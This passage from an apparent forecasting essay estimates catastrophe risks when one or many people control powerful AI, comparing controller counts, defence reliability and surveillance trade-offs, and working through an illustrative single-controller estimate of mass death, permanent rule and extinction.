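Lowering the guess hardly affects the arithmetic mean or the mixture, but it cuts the geometric mean by three-quarters. There have been too few elected leaders with unchecked power for anyone to distinguish 0.5% from 0.005%, so a method that is very sensitive to that difference is a poor choice here.

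The mixture seems the best of the three, but almost half of its 10.9% comes from the colonial powers, which have only 15% of the weight. Someone who thinks a controller is nothing like a colonial power could drop that class and split its weight proportionally between the other two, which would give 6.9%. Forecasters who disagree should compare their weights for the most alarming class before arguing about formulas.

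### One controller or many

If *N* people can each cause a catastrophe alone, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

At a *p* of 3%, the chance that at least one controller misuses the AI is 26% with ten controllers and 95% with a hundred. This arithmetic underlies Herd's preference for very few controllers, but it rests on three assumptions that cousin_it and others who favour spreading control have good reason to question.

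The controllers may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they all share a dangerous circumstance, such as an arms race or a fanatical creed, which gives each a 25.5% chance of causing catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 0.5% chance. Each controller's average chance is still 3%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred controllers causes catastrophe falls from 95% to 45%. If they were so alike that they always acted together, the risk would be 3% however many there were.

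Each of them would also have less power. A hundred people with equally good systems have no decisive advantage over one another, so a person who wants catastrophe may fail to bring it about. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, *p* falls to 0.3%, and the risk from a hundred people is 26%. Spreading control among *N* people leaves the total risk about the same as with one person when the chance of success is roughly 1/*N*. For the total to be no worse, attempts must fail about nine times in ten with ten holders, and 99 times in a hundred with a hundred.

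The remaining assumption is that nobody defends the others. cousin_it thinks the defence would usually win, because technology advances for everyone. Someone else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and a police drone could shoot down an assassin's. He argues that even now only powerful states can build nuclear weapons, and that taking over the world will keep moving further out of reach. A reader replied that this is a bet that the defence will beat every weapon a small group ever becomes able to get. Herd agreed that this was a better way to put it than his own. cousin_it conceded that someone might invent a doomsday machine that fits in a basement, which his argument doesn't cover.

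We can put rough numbers on the bet. Martin examines eight weapons technologies that AI might improve. He treats bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term dangers, places drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research later, and puts advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit last. If the defence against each of the eight independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance of a gap in at least one is 34%. Any attacker can use a gap, so the risk is the chance of a gap multiplied by the chance that at least one holder wants to use it.

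| Assumption | 1 holder | 10 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and each can act alone | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% chance of a shared danger | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 10% of attempts succeed against the others | 3% | 3% | 26% |
| Defence 95% reliable in each of eight fields | 3% | 9% | 32% |
| Defence 99% reliable in each of eight fields | 3% | 2% | 7% |

The risk from a single holder stays at 3% in every row because he has no rivals to stop him. With ten holders and very good defences, spreading control is slightly safer than concentrating it. With a hundred, the defences have to be about 99.6% reliable in each field to match the single holder's risk. Adding more holders beyond that makes little difference, because at least one of the first hundred almost certainly wants to attack, and the risk then depends on whether there is a gap in the defences.

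Both writers think that *p* depends on the arrangement. Herd expects rivals to act out of fear, which would raise *p*. If it rose from 3% to 6%, the chance that at least one of ten independent holders misuses AI would be 46%. cousin_it agrees that a few competing overlords would be dreadful, but he would give AI to many more people. Herd's alternative, a single controller, would also be dangerous to reach. 80,000 Hours points out that the transition might greatly raise the stakes of competition and tempt powerful people into reckless moves. The 3% in the first column doesn't include the risk from that struggle.

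These figures are for destruction, which one person can cause. A permanent ruler has to defeat everyone else and keep them subdued, which is much harder when a hundred others have similar systems. Herd has the stronger case on extinction-level weapons, unless defences turn out to be extraordinarily good, while cousin_it has the stronger case on permanent rule. If destruction would be the worse outcome but permanent rule is far more likely under one controller, the choice between one controller and many depends on how much worse a forecaster thinks destruction would be.

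The two risks are hard to trade off, because someone would probably have to watch a hundred holders to stop them from building weapons. Herd argues that this would take surveillance of every workshop and data centre, and that whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to avoid. Clare's profile describes a similar route, one of four, in which institutions set up to prevent catastrophe gradually fall into totalitarian hands. Herd concedes that cryptography and publicly verifiable AI systems might make it possible to share the surveillance, but nobody has shown in detail how that would work.

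### An illustrative estimate for one controller

The following estimate illustrates the method. Some inputs come from the historical samples, but many are invented, and readers can replace any they disagree with. The estimate assumes that one person already controls powerful AI and that we don't know who he is or how he gained power. It covers his first twenty years in control.

Mass death here means that the controller orders or knowingly accepts the deaths of at least 50,000 civilians. The forecaster starts with the autocrats' rate of 0.5% a year, which gives 9.5% over twenty years, then multiplies the odds by one number for the effects of AI and another for how the controller reached power. Both numbers are 1 in the central case. The number for AI could be as low as 0.25, as the optimist thought, or as high as 3, as the pessimist thought. The number for the route to power could be as low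 as 0.5 or as high as 1.5.

For permanent rule, she estimates a 60% chance that he wants to keep power for good and a 70% chance that he reaches a position the people he rules cannot end, which multiply to 42%. The second figure is below 100% because a real controller's hold on power may be less complete than the definition requires.

She estimates the chance of extinction or extreme suffering by adding two probabilities. She puts the chance that the controller has serious ill will towards others at 10%, and the chance that such a person acts on it on a vast scale at 10%, which together give 1%. A controller without ill will might cause the same outcome through conviction or indifference, and she puts that at another 1%, for a total of 2%.

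Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Outcome | Result from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate among past autocrats | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | Mass death | 4.9% to 18% |
| Years in power | 7 | 20 | 50 | Mass death | 3.4% to 22% |
| Effect of AI on the odds | × 0.25 | × 1 | × 3 | Mass death | 2.6% to 24% |
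| Effect of route to power on the odds | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1.5 | Mass death | 5.0% to 14% |
| He wants to keep power for good | 30% | 60% | 90% | Permanent rule | 21% to 63% |
| He manages to, if he wants to | 20% | 70% | 95% | Permanent rule | 12% to 57% |
| He has serious ill will | 1% | 10% | 30% | Extinction or extreme suffering | 1.1% to 4% |
| He acts on it on a vast scale | 1% | 10% | 50% | Extinction or extreme suffering | 1.1% to 6% |
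| Conviction or indifference leads there | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Extinction or extreme suffering | 1.1% to 6% |

The estimate for mass death depends most on the effect of AI, and almost as much on the length of the reign. Historians could improve the estimate of the yearly rate by counting more carefully, but most of the uncertainty would remain even with a perfect count, because no past ruler had powerful AI.

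The estimate for mass death is 0.2% with all four inputs at their low ends and 75% with all four at their high ends. The forecaster is unlikely to be wrong about every input in the same direction. If her errors are independent, she can square the change each input makes to the logarithm of the odds, add the squares and take the square root, doing this separately for the low and high ends. This gives a range of about 1% to 37%, which is still very wide. If she reported only the central estimate of 9.5%, she would be claiming far more knowledge than she has.

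For permanent rule, the controller's ability to hold on to power matters slightly more than his wish to. The illustration also differs most from Clare in its estimate of that ability. Replacing its 70% with Clare's original 1% lowers the probability of permanent rule from 42% to 0.6%. Part of that gap arises because Clare was estimating the chance of rule that literally never ends, while in the illustration, rule is permanent if the ruled have no way to end it.

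The three outcomes can overlap, so the chance of at least one is between 42%, if the other two happen only under permanent rulers, and 54%, if no two happen together. Someone who doesn't count permanent rule as a catastrophe would get between 9.5% and 11.5% from the same inputs. That choice of definition lowers the total by more than thirty percentage points, and evidence about controllers can't settle it.
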